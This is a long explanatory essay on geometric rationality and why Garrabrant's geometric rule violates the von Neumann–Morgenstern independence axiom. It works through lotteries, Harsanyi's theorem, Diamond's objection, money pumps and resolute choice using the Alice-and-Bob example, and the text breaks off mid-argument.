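# Why geometric rationality violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom

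## Expected utility, the independence axiom and the geometric rule

Geometric rationality is a proposal about how to choose under uncertainty when one choice has to serve several sets of preferences, whether those of several people or the conflicting wishes of one person. An agent that follows it will sometimes strictly prefer a coin flip between two options to either option. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, does not allow this. Scott Garrabrant (2022) defends such agents in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight essays on the forum LessWrong, and rejects the independence axiom, the condition in expected utility theory that rules them out.

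### Lotteries and the four axioms

Expected utility theory deals with preferences between gambles. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) worked out in the 1940s, the gambles are lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A sure thing is a lottery with all its probability on one outcome. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, and a mixture of two lotteries gives one of them with probability p and the other otherwise. Under the ordinary laws of probability, a mixture reduces to a single lottery over the final outcomes. For example, if a fair coin decides between a holiday in Cardiff and a second fair coin flip between Amsterdam and Bangkok, the result is a lottery with a half chance of Cardiff and a quarter chance of each of the other two.

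Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions on an agent's preferences. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), put into words, they are:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
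- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C, for every C and every non-zero chance of A or B.

Their theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expectation of a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. The expectation is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different units and zeros.

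The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the three holidays to show how utilities are derived from preferences. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. Both scales represent the person's preferences equally well. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, we can't tell from two people's utility functions which of them cares more about going to Cardiff, and any rule for combining several utility functions has to address this problem.

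### What independence does

Under the independence axiom, whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect which one a person prefers. Suppose two raffles sell tickets at the same price, and each gives a 60 percent chance of a weekend in Amsterdam. The other 40 percent is a weekend in Bangkok in the first raffle and in Cardiff in the second. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should buy the second ticket, whether or not they like Amsterdam.

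The proof of the theorem also relies mainly on this axiom. Continuity implies that each outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery can serve as the outcome's utility. Independence lets an agent replace each prize in a larger lottery with its equivalent lottery without changing how good the larger lottery is. After every replacement, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. For example, a fair coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff has a utility of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. Preferences are therefore linear in probability, meaning that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts.

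An average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged. So an agent that maximizes expected utility may be indifferent between a coin flip and its two results, but it can never strictly prefer the flip to both. *unpacking geometric rationality* (2025), an explainer of Garrabrant's sequence, makes the same point by noting that moving all the probability in a randomized choice onto its best option never lowers the expected utility.

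There is some dispute about how much of decision theory depends on this axiom. *On The Independence Axiom*, another LessWrong essay, compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate. Without it, an agent can still rank lotteries consistently and represent that ranking with a numerical function, but the function need not be an expectation. People also violate the axiom in practice. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, they choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the sure money. When the 66 percent chance of $2,400 that both options share is replaced with a 66 percent chance of nothing, many of the same people switch to the riskier option, although both options changed in the same way. Their reason is usually that a small risk of getting nothing looks worse when the alternative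 is certain. Garrabrant objects to independence for a different reason, fairness between competing sets of preferences, and the objection rests on a different kind of average.

### The geometric expectation

The ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. When all the probabilities are equal, it is the geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product.

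*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* uses the example of a fair coin that multiplies a quantity by 1.5 if it lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The ordinary expectation of the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. The geometric expectation is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent. The ordinary expectation describes what happens when many people each take the gamble once and pool the proceeds, which leaves each about 5 percent ahead. The geometric expectation describes what happens when one person repeatedly bets everything they have. That person will almost certainly end up with less than they started with, losing about 5 percent per toss in the long run.

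Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logarithm of a geometric expectation is the ordinary expectation of the logarithm. In the coin example, the logarithms of 1.5 and 0.6 are about 0.405 and −0.511. They average −0.053, whose exponential is again 0.949. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the option with the highest geometric expectation also has the highest expected logarithm. Garrabrant prefers the geometric form because it keeps its units. The geometric expectation of a sum of money is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a "log dollar" is. The values must not be negative, and any chance of a zero, however small, makes the whole product zero.

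### Garrabrant's rule

Garrabrant uses the term "geometric rationality" for a family of methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation. Garrabrant lists Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and Thompson sampling as the three main members, with Bayesian updating as an arguable fourth. Nash bargaining settles a joint decision by maximizing the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Kelly betting sizes each bet to maximize the geometric expectation of the bettor's wealth. In Thompson sampling, an agent that is still learning takes each action with a probability equal to its credence that the action is the best one. Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022) derives Thompson sampling by maximizing the agent's chance of picking the best action, using a geometric expectation over its hypotheses about its surroundings.

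For most of the sequence the idea stays deliberately loose. The seventh essay, which takes up the conflict with the VNM axioms, gives a precise definition. An agent is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution over utility functions such that the agent ranks every lottery by a two-step calculation. First take each utility function's ordinary expectation under the lottery. Then take the geometric expectation of those results over the distribution. With utility functions U₁ to Uₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, the score of a lottery L is

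score(L) = (expectation of U₁ under L)^w₁ × … × (expectation of Uₙ under L)^wₙ

and the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its score is at least as high. This is the geometric rule. Each utility function belongs to a sub-agent, which may be a person in a group or one strand of a single person's preferences, and the weights determine how much each sub-agent counts. Garrabrant also reads them as probabilities of turning out to be each person, for someone choosing before they know who they are. The definition comes with a warning: Garrabrant does not think it good enough in general and wants it to apply to that one essay only.

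If all the weight falls on one utility function, the exponent is 1 and the score is that function's expected utility. Every VNM agent with a bounded utility function is therefore geometrically rational, provided the function is shifted so that it is never negative. But a geometrically rational agent that ranks a mixture above both of its parts is not a VNM agent.

Multiplying also removes the need to put different sub-agents' utilities on a common scale. If one sub-agent's utilities all double, every lottery's score rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But adding a constant to one sub-agent's utilities can change the ranking, and the VNM theorem does not determine a zero point. Anyone using the geometric rule therefore has to choose a zero for each sub-agent before calculating anything. In Nash bargaining, the zero is what each party would get if the talks failed.

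### Why the order of averaging matters

Kelly betting is the clearest case of using a geometric expectation without violating independence. Suppose a bettor has $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on heads gives the highest ordinary expectation, $120, but a geometric expectation of zero. The Kelly bettor stakes $20, which leaves $120 or $80 and a geometric expectation of about $102. This bettor is maximizing expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of wealth. All four axioms hold as long as no outcome leaves the bettor with nothing. If ruin is possible, continuity fails, because a Kelly bettor will not accept any chance of it, however small, for any prize.

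*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* objects to this translation into logarithms because two people could agree on how good every outcome is and still average differently. Calling one of them a logarithmic maximizer conflates how they value outcomes with how they average over them. A commenter on the essay replies that VNM utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation the agent's behavior maximizes, so a "geometric expectation of utility" makes no sense. If the only question is which preferences are possible, the commenter is right. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proves that an agent satisfies the VNM axioms if and only if it maximizes the geometric expectation of some function. The same holds for the harmonic mean and a large family of other averages, so switching averages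 changes how the agent is described but not which preferences it can have.

An ordinary expectation of ordinary expectations collapses into one ordinary expectation over every pairing of a utility function with an outcome, and a geometric expectation of geometric expectations collapses in the same way. The geometric rule has an ordinary expectation inside a geometric one, and that combination does not collapse. Taking the logarithm of the score gives a weighted sum of logarithms of expectations, whereas a VNM agent would need an expectation of logarithms. A logarithm does turn a Kelly bettor into an expected utility maximizer, but I think *unpacking geometric rationality* is mistaken in suggesting that it would do the same for someone who follows the geometric rule.

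A small example shows what the order does. Two sub-agents with equal weight disagree about a Saturday. The first values the mountains at 0.8 and the sea at 0.2, and the second has it the other way round. The scores under each order of averaging are:

| Average over outcomes | Average over sub-agents | Mountains | Sea | Fair coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
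| Geometric | Geometric | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary | Geometric (the geometric rule) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The coin flip scores highest only under the geometric rule. Each sub-agent has an expected utility of 0.5 before the coin lands, and a geometric average is higher when the same total is spread more evenly. Reversing the order produces an agent that avoids the flip. That avoidance also conflicts with independence, but it has nothing to do with fairness.

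When a reader asked how the definition covers Kelly betting, Garrabrant answered that it is more centrally about Nash bargaining, and that Kelly betting counts as VNM rational because it maximizes a logarithmic utility function. Elsewhere in the sequence, though, Garrabrant derives the Kelly bet as a bargain between the bettor's possible future selves. The self who will see heads controls $60 of the $100 and bets it on heads, and the self who will see tails bets the other $40 on tails, which leaves the usual Kelly stake of $20 on heads. In that derivation, the outer, geometric average covers the uncertainty about the coin, so there is almost nothing left for the inner one to average over.

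Someone therefore has to decide which uncertainties go inside and which go outside a boundary that *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* calls the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. One part may lose out completely to others inside the boundary if that makes the total larger, but each part has a claim to a share across it. If the boundary takes in too much, a single sub-agent with enormous utilities can claim nearly all the resources. If it takes in too little, the agent may spread its actions in proportion to their value and never fully pursue the best one. Garrabrant offers no general method for drawing the boundary and thinks the right place depends on the context.

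## How the geometric rule breaks independence

Suppose two sub-agents with equal weight share a choice between options A and B. The first sub-agent values A at 1 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 1. The geometric rule scores each option by the square root of the product of the sub-agents' expected utilities, so A and B both score 0. A fair coin flip between A and B gives each sub-agent an expected utility of 0.5 and scores the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers the flip to either A or B.

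### Why a VNM agent never prefers the flip

The independence axiom rules this out directly, without any mention of utility functions. Take two lotteries A and B, where A is at least as good as B. According to the axiom, mixing the same third lottery into both leaves their order unchanged. The third lottery can be anything, so let it be A. Mixing A with A just gives A back, and mixing B with A gives a coin flip between the two. For any probability p below one, then,

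A = pA + (1 − p)A is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)B.

So the flip is never better than A. The proof doesn't use transitivity or continuity, so giving up either would not allow the preference.

The geometric rule keeps the other three axioms. It ranks lotteries by a numerical score, so completeness and transitivity hold. Continuity holds when there are finitely many utility functions. As probability moves gradually from one lottery to another, each sub-agent's expected utility changes gradually, and so does the product. For any lottery ranked between the two, some mixture of them therefore has the same score.

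The geometric rule satisfies continuity even when some utilities are zero, because each sub-agent first averages over outcomes in the ordinary way. In the opening example, a lottery with a 99 percent chance of A and a 1 percent chance of B scores about 0.1, and the score falls gradually to 0 as the chance of B falls to 0. A Kelly bettor, by contrast, violates continuity when ruin is possible.

### Alice and Bob

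Garrabrant argues against independence with a story about a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears about a job in California. They think he has an 80 percent chance of an offer, which they would accept. California would be much better than either city for Bob and about as good as Boston for Alice. While they wait, they decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the offer. Bob does very well in 80 percent of cases, so they think Alice should get her way in the rest.

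An 80 percent chance of California, added to both sides, has reversed the couple's ranking of Atlanta and Boston, which independence forbids. Garrabrant gives no utilities for the story, so these are purely illustrative:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the products rank the options in the same order as their square roots, so we can leave the roots out. Boston beats Atlanta, and California beats both. If California has some chance of happening, the couple has to compare whole policies:

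| Chance of California | "Otherwise Atlanta" | "Otherwise Boston" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| 50 percent | 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575 | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| 80 percent | 0.56 × 0.82 = 0.4592 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |

In each product, the first number is Alice's expected utility and the second is Bob's. Whether the product rises or falls depends on the proportion by which each number changes. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 60 percent and cuts Bob's by 80 percent. With an 80 percent chance of California, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 12 percent and cuts Bob's by only about 9 percent. The preference switches from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of California passes 17/27, or about 63 percent.

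At that point, the two policies tie at about 0.407. A third policy, flipping a fair coin between Atlanta and Boston if the offer doesn't come, scores higher, at about 0.412. The couple's reversal and their preference for coin flips therefore have the same cause. But when California isn't an option, a flip between the two cities scores 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195, which is worse than moving to Boston.

### Where Bob's zero lies

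All of these results depend on where the zero of each utility scale is set. Suppose we add 1 to each of Bob's utilities, which makes them 1.1, 1.5 and 2. Bob still ranks every lottery as before, but Atlanta now scores 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 and Boston scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The couple moves to Atlanta whether or not there is a job in California, so the reversal disappears. Adding anything more than about 0.57 has this effect. Raising Bob's utilities makes his losses proportionally smaller, which gives him less influence over the choice.

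A couple that added up utilities would not have this problem, since an extra constant raises every total equally. But they would need a common unit. With the original numbers, Boston's total is 1.0 and Atlanta's is 0.9, but doubling Alice's utilities changes the totals to 1.5 and 1.7, so the couple would choose Atlanta. If they multiplied utilities, the same doubling would double both products and leave their ranking unchanged.

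The same difficulty arises in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) for a family of group decision rules that includes the two-person product. Measuring one person's utility differently turns their rule into a different rule, and to interpret it, Epstein and Segal have to assume that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another. If Alice and Bob set their zeros at the outcome of failing to agree, as in Nash bargaining, and that outcome were divorce, their choice of city would depend partly on how well each would manage alone. I don't think this undermines the case against independence, but it makes the choice of zeros a substantive judgment about how much say each of them gets.

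### Putting the offer into the outcome

One commenter on Garrabrant's essay argues that the couple only seems to violate independence because the story describes the outcomes too coarsely. Living in Atlanta after Bob missed out on a job may be a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was never a job. A single utility function could rank Atlanta above Boston in the first situation and below it in the second. The commenter finds this more natural because the couple's preferences would then depend on events in the world rather than on the probabilities of those events.

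This works if we look at only one probability. If no offer comes, an expected utility maximizer compares the utilities of Atlanta and Boston. The chance of getting no offer multiplies both utilities equally, so it can't affect which is larger. But Alice and Bob choose Boston if the offer had a 50 percent chance and Atlanta if it had an 80 percent chance. Bob applied and didn't get the job in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on those facts can produce both choices.

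A defender of independence could go further and include the probability in the outcome, so that the couple ends up in "Atlanta after losing an 80 percent chance of California". The philosopher John Broome argued similarly about lotteries over scarce goods. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney. Many people think the hospital should draw lots, even though giving it to either patient would be equally good. If fairness is the reason, then getting a kidney through a fair draw is a different outcome from being given one without a draw, and the preference for the draw fits expected utility theory.

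Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, think there is some truth in this reply, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. The worry about contradiction applies to Alice and Bob. The VNM axioms require preferences over every lottery, including one that gives "Atlanta after losing an 80 percent chance of California" for certain. But if Atlanta was certain, there was no chance of California to lose. Bradley and Stefánsson favor a theory in which people can care about chances directly. That may well be the right way to describe the couple, but it gives up the idea that first attracted the commenter, that only events should matter.

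### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Another commenter accepts the couple's choice but objects to calling it a preference. The commenter argues that a group can have practical reasons to use an odd decision rule, but that only a weighted sum of its members' utilities behaves like a preference. The commenter relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state Harsanyi's theorem with three premises. The first two are that each person's evaluation of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's does too. The third is that the group respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Together these imply that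 the group ranks lotteries by a sum of individual utilities, with a suitable unit chosen for each person's scale. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors gave sound proofs.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum by comparing two lotteries. In the first, a coin decides whether Alice and Bob both get a prize or neither does. In the second, the coin decides which one of them gets a prize. Each person has a one-half chance of a prize in either lottery, so by unanimity the two lotteries are equally good for the group. If the group satisfies the VNM axioms, the value of each lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. If neither getting a prize has value 0, the value of both getting a prize must equal the value of only Alice getting one plus the value of only Bob getting one.

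The geometric rule is consistent with the first half of this argument. If a prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0, both lotteries score 0.5. But each possible outcome of the second lottery scores 0, so the lottery's score is not the average of its outcomes' scores. The couple keeps the unanimity premise, at least as long as neither person's expected utility is zero. Alice and Bob each satisfy all four axioms as individuals, but the couple drops independence for the group. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that axiom, so it can't show that the couple is mistaken to drop it.

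The economist Peter Diamond rejected that premise in 1967. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates his example with two people who value two policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in the opening example. A utilitarian who weights both people equally is indifferent between choosing the first policy and flipping a fair coin to decide, but Diamond thought that fairness favors the flip. A general dislike of inequality doesn't explain this preference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a group can add up the square roots of people's well-being, which makes five units each better than ten for one person and none for the other. That group satisfies independence, but it is still indifferent between the first policy and the flip, because every outcome is equally unequal.

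Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who act for others should follow, if anything, higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts Amartya Sen's reply that a higher standard need not mean the independence axiom. I think Sen was right, because Harsanyi assumed that independence is a standard of rationality. Epstein and Segal discuss two of Harsanyi's other arguments, which are harder to dismiss.

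One objection is that if flipping a coin is fairer than choosing a winner, then flipping again should still be fairer after the coin has landed, so the group will keep flipping forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the first flip changes the situation. Both people have had their chance, so they no longer have equal claims. Their reply requires the group to give weight to chances that have already passed, and the same requirement determines what happens when someone offers Alice and Bob a trade.

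Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be any fairer than the biological lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal agree that natural chance can serve as the lottery. Suppose transplants were free and safe, and the state could force a randomly chosen person to swap a healthy organ for someone else's failed one. They point out that a utilitarian would be indifferent to this policy. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, judged from before the organ failed, another lottery would make things worse. But they leave open when to start counting chances. If Bob's good luck earlier in life counts, Alice might have a claim to Atlanta even if California never comes up.

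Epstein and Segal also show that a group can give up independence and still have a principled rule. In its place they put two conditions:

- **Mixture symmetry:** if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between a 30–70 mixture of them and a 70–30 mixture.
- **Randomization preference:** if the group is indifferent between two lotteries that its members rank in opposite ways, it strictly prefers a fair coin flip between them.

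Together with unanimity and continuity, these conditions force the group to rank lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two people whom the rule treats alike, one such family is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. As λ approaches 1, the ranking approaches Harsanyi's sum. When λ is 0, it is the geometric rule with equal weights. This is also why a *fair* coin was the best policy when Alice and Bob's two plans tied. With three or more sub-agents the product is no longer quadratic, and mixture symmetry can fail.

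This leaves open whether a couple can have preferences. Garrabrant asked the commenter why Bob can have them if the couple can't, given that Bob also has conflicting wishes. The commenter answered that group choices don't behave like preferences, but that is true by definition if "preference" means something that satisfies the VNM axioms. Garrabrant would apply the geometric rule to Bob's own wishes as well. This is mathematically possible, since each wish can enter the couple's score directly with a share of Bob's weight, but each then needs its own zero point. Diamond's argument is also about fairness between people, who can complain if a decision ignores them. It is less clear that fairness applies between Bob's wish for a quiet life and his ambition.

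### Compensation

A commenter suggests that if the offer doesn't come, the couple could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one, perhaps through money or housework. If Bob gives Alice 0.35 in Boston, she has 0.85 and he has 0.15. Both are better off than in Atlanta, where she would have 0.8 and he would have 0.1.

Garrabrant accepts this. If the couple can transfer utility freely at some exchange rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate and make the transfers afterwards. The geometric rule leads to the same choice of city. When they can divide a total expected utility of T however they like, an equal split gives the highest product, T/2 × T/2, so they should pick the policy with the largest total. Because that total is an ordinary expectation, their choices between cities satisfy independence again. Boston's total of 1.0 is higher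 than Atlanta's 0.9, so they should prefer Boston whatever the chance of California.

The example therefore needs efficient compensation to be unavailable. Garrabrant chose a large, lifelong decision to make that plausible, and it is even more plausible for a kidney. Epstein and Segal likewise note that a group doesn't need to randomize if it can give people the same utilities by dividing up goods. Most real couples can probably compensate each other in part. Bob can't give Alice Atlanta, but he can let her choose the house, and the more he can make up to her this way, the less reason they have to let a lost chance of California decide where they live.

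## Whether the violation can be exploited

The standard argument that violating independence is irrational is that it costs the agent money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. Alice and Bob seem easy to exploit this way because they prefer Atlanta to Boston when California has an 80 percent chance, but Boston to Atlanta when California isn't an option.

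### Building the pump

Suppose the couple starts with the plan "otherwise Boston", and a trader offers to change it to "otherwise Atlanta" for a small fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.005. After the fee, the new plan gives Alice 0.555 and Bob 0.815. The product of their utilities is about 0.452, compared with 0.45 under the original plan, so they pay the fee.

If Bob gets the job, they have given something up for a change that made no difference. If he doesn't, the trader comes back and offers to change Atlanta to Boston. Comparing the two cities again, they prefer Boston enough to give up another 0.2 each to go there. They end up in Boston, where they were originally heading, after giving something up for each change.

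A preference for coin flips is even easier to exploit. The two sub-agents who disagreed about the mountains and the sea would each pay almost 0.1 for a fair flip. If they want to flip again after each toss, as Harsanyi's objection implies, a trader could charge them every time.

Garrabrant replies that Alice and Bob would refuse the second trade because they are happy to move to Atlanta. Garrabrant calls the couple updateless, meaning that when they choose, they still give weight to possible worlds their observations have ruled out. They would pay to swap Atlanta for Boston if California had never been possible. Epstein and Segal, in their reply to Harsanyi, prevent the sale of coin flips in the same way.

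### What the reply gives up

Anyone who gives this reply rejects a premise of a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* considers that result the best argument for the axiom. It assumes that agents follow through on their plans over time and that their choices satisfy separability, which means that a choice depends only on what is still possible, not on branches already ruled out. Decision theorists often call separability "consequentialism", but it is different from the ethical theory of that name.

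The couple's situation shows why the two conditions imply independence. Once the offer has failed, separability requires Alice and Bob to choose as if California had never been possible, so they choose Boston. If they also follow through on their plans, the plan they made beforehand must have been "otherwise Boston". This holds however likely California was and however good it would have been, so neither can affect how they rank the two cities. Hammond later derived independence again, along with completeness and transitivity, from a condition on planning in decision trees.

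Garrabrant's couple follows through on its plan and gives up separability. *On The Independence Axiom* defends the same approach, arguing that independence is sufficient to avoid exploitation but not necessary. Its main example is ergodicity economics, which ranks gambles by the long-run growth they would give a single investor. Some commenters doubted that such an investor violates independence at all. One pointed out that expected utility maximizers stick to their plans too, so the essay needed a case in which comparing the options again would overturn the plan, as it would for Alice and Bob's plan to move to Atlanta.

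### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want later and considers only plans they will actually carry out. A resolute chooser, an idea that Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book, picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. If the trader offers Alice and Bob the two swaps above, the results are:

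| Way of choosing | Swaps they pay for | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Both | 0.455 | 0.855 | 0.389 |
| Sophisticated | Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Resolute | Only the swap to Atlanta | 0.555 | 0.815 | 0.452 |

The sophisticated couple knows that they would pay to go to Boston if the offer failed. They therefore cannot carry out the plan "otherwise Atlanta" unless they find a way to bind themselves, so they keep "otherwise Boston".

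*On The Independence Axiom* originally concluded that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected this in a comment, and the essay now includes a note accepting the correction. Sophisticated choosers can be money-pumped on the usual definition, because they can pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

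Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a pump that works against them. In the couple's version, they start with "otherwise Atlanta", the plan they prefer. If the job falls through, the trader will offer them a free swap to Boston, unless they each pay a fee of 0.005 beforehand. The sophisticated couple predicts that they would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing "otherwise Boston", which scores 0.45. Paying scores 0.452, so they pay. They lose the fee whether or not Bob gets the job, even though they could have kept "otherwise Atlanta" for free by turning down both offers.

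The couple's payment arguably bought useful protection from their own later choice, but a resolute couple, which sticks to its original plan, gets the same protection for free.

### The case against resolute choice

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops looking plausible once its workings are explained. If Alice and Bob prefer Boston after the offer fails but go to Atlanta because that was the plan, they act against their own preference, and their reason for making the plan no longer serves anything they want. If adopting the plan instead changes what they prefer, they escape the pump only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit.

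They could also make the plan binding, so that they can no longer choose Boston. Gustafsson answers that this adds an option missing from the original problem, and that its drawbacks could outweigh its benefits. They might instead have a separate preference for being steadfast, but he thinks this belongs with the rest of their preferences. A weaker rule, to follow a plan unless one prefers to deviate, doesn't help a couple who prefer to deviate.

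The essay replies that a resolute agent's preferences concern whole courses of events and never change, so the agent never acts against them. Garrabrant similarly argues that Alice and Bob still prefer Atlanta after the offer fails, because they care about what could have happened as well as what did.

Gustafsson also discusses this kind of agent. He grants that some money pumps may become impossible to construct if outcomes include facts about the rest of the decision tree, but he objects that it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake. I don't think this objection works against Alice and Bob, because they don't have to care about the plan. They would choose Atlanta even if they had never made one. They care that Bob had a good chance of getting what he wanted. Many people think that a patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney has less to complain about than one who never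 got a chance, and that view doesn't seem irrational.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a more general version of this point in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* A money pump requires the same outcome to appear at several points in a series of choices. Outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about, so if the agent cares about fairness, the same outcome may never appear twice. Schwarz suggests applying the argument only to someone who cares about nothing but money. If it works there, one could argue that expected utility is the simplest general rule that gives the right answer in that case. This would be much weaker evidence against the couple than a money pump. But if past chances are part of the outcomes, it is less clear that the couple violates independence.

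In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to actions one at a time. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

### When both people expect to do worse

The geometric rule can cause trouble even without a trader. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, studies ex-ante prioritarianism, a moral theory that gives extra weight to people who are worse off. The theory takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and adds up the results. If the function is a logarithm, the theory ranks options exactly as the geometric rule with equal weights does. Gustafsson's proof that the theory violates sequential ex-ante Pareto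 covers every function of this kind, so it applies to the geometric rule whenever utilities are positive.

Here is an example with numbers that fit his proof. Alice and Bob toss a fair coin, and Alice wins on heads. After the toss, they can either take 10 units of well-being each or give the winner 16 and the loser 5. Before the toss, their options look like this:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
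|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally either way | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Favor Alice on heads, split equally on tails | 13 | 7.5 | 97.5 |
| Favor the winner either way | 10.5 | 10.5 | 110.25 |

Before the toss, favoring the winner is better for both of them than always splitting equally, because it gives each an expected 10.5 instead of 10. But after the toss, an equal split scores 10 × 10 = 100 and favoring the winner scores 16 × 5 = 80. If they choose afresh then, they will split equally however the coin lands, and each will get 10. Being sophisticated doesn't help, because their only choice comes after the toss, when no risk remains.

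The example also violates statewise dominance, the principle that a plan is better if its result is better in every possible case. The geometric rule ranks the equal split higher after heads and after tails, but lower before the toss. Alexandrie (2023) notes in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* that ex-ante prioritarianism conflicts with statewise dominance.

The choice between Atlanta and Boston is less troubling in this respect, because only Alice is hurt if she and Bob reconsider after the offer fails. Her expected utility falls from 0.56 to 0.5, while Bob's rises from 0.82 to 0.9.

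Resolute choice solves the coin problem because favoring the winner scores highest when judged from before the toss, and a resolute couple sticks to that plan. Gustafsson objects that they would then knowingly favor the person who is already better off, which defeats the purpose of prioritarianism. This objection is serious for a prioritarian but matters less to Garrabrant, whose couple wanted both people to have a fair chance, which they did. Gustafsson also objects that there is no good way to choose the standpoint from which to judge a plan, and this objection applies to Garrabrant too.

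### From which standpoint?

Garrabrant lets the couple follow a policy they never considered. In one version of the story, they get the job offer and decide to move to California, but the offer disappears overnight. They first compare Atlanta and Boston after that. They can still choose Atlanta because they would have chosen it if they had considered this possibility beforehand.

The plan they would have made depends on the probabilities they would have used. If they had given California a 50 percent chance, they would have planned on Boston and would now go there, even though the job they lost and the two cities they face are the same.

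One might answer that the chance was in fact 80 percent, so they should use that number. But it wasn't always 80 percent. Suppose that a year earlier, Bob had a 25 percent chance of an interview that went well. A good interview would give him an 80 percent chance of the job, and a bad one would give him none. At that time, California had a 20 percent chance, and there was a 5 percent chance of a good interview followed by no offer, which is what happened. If they plan on Boston after a bad interview, they have two options for this case:

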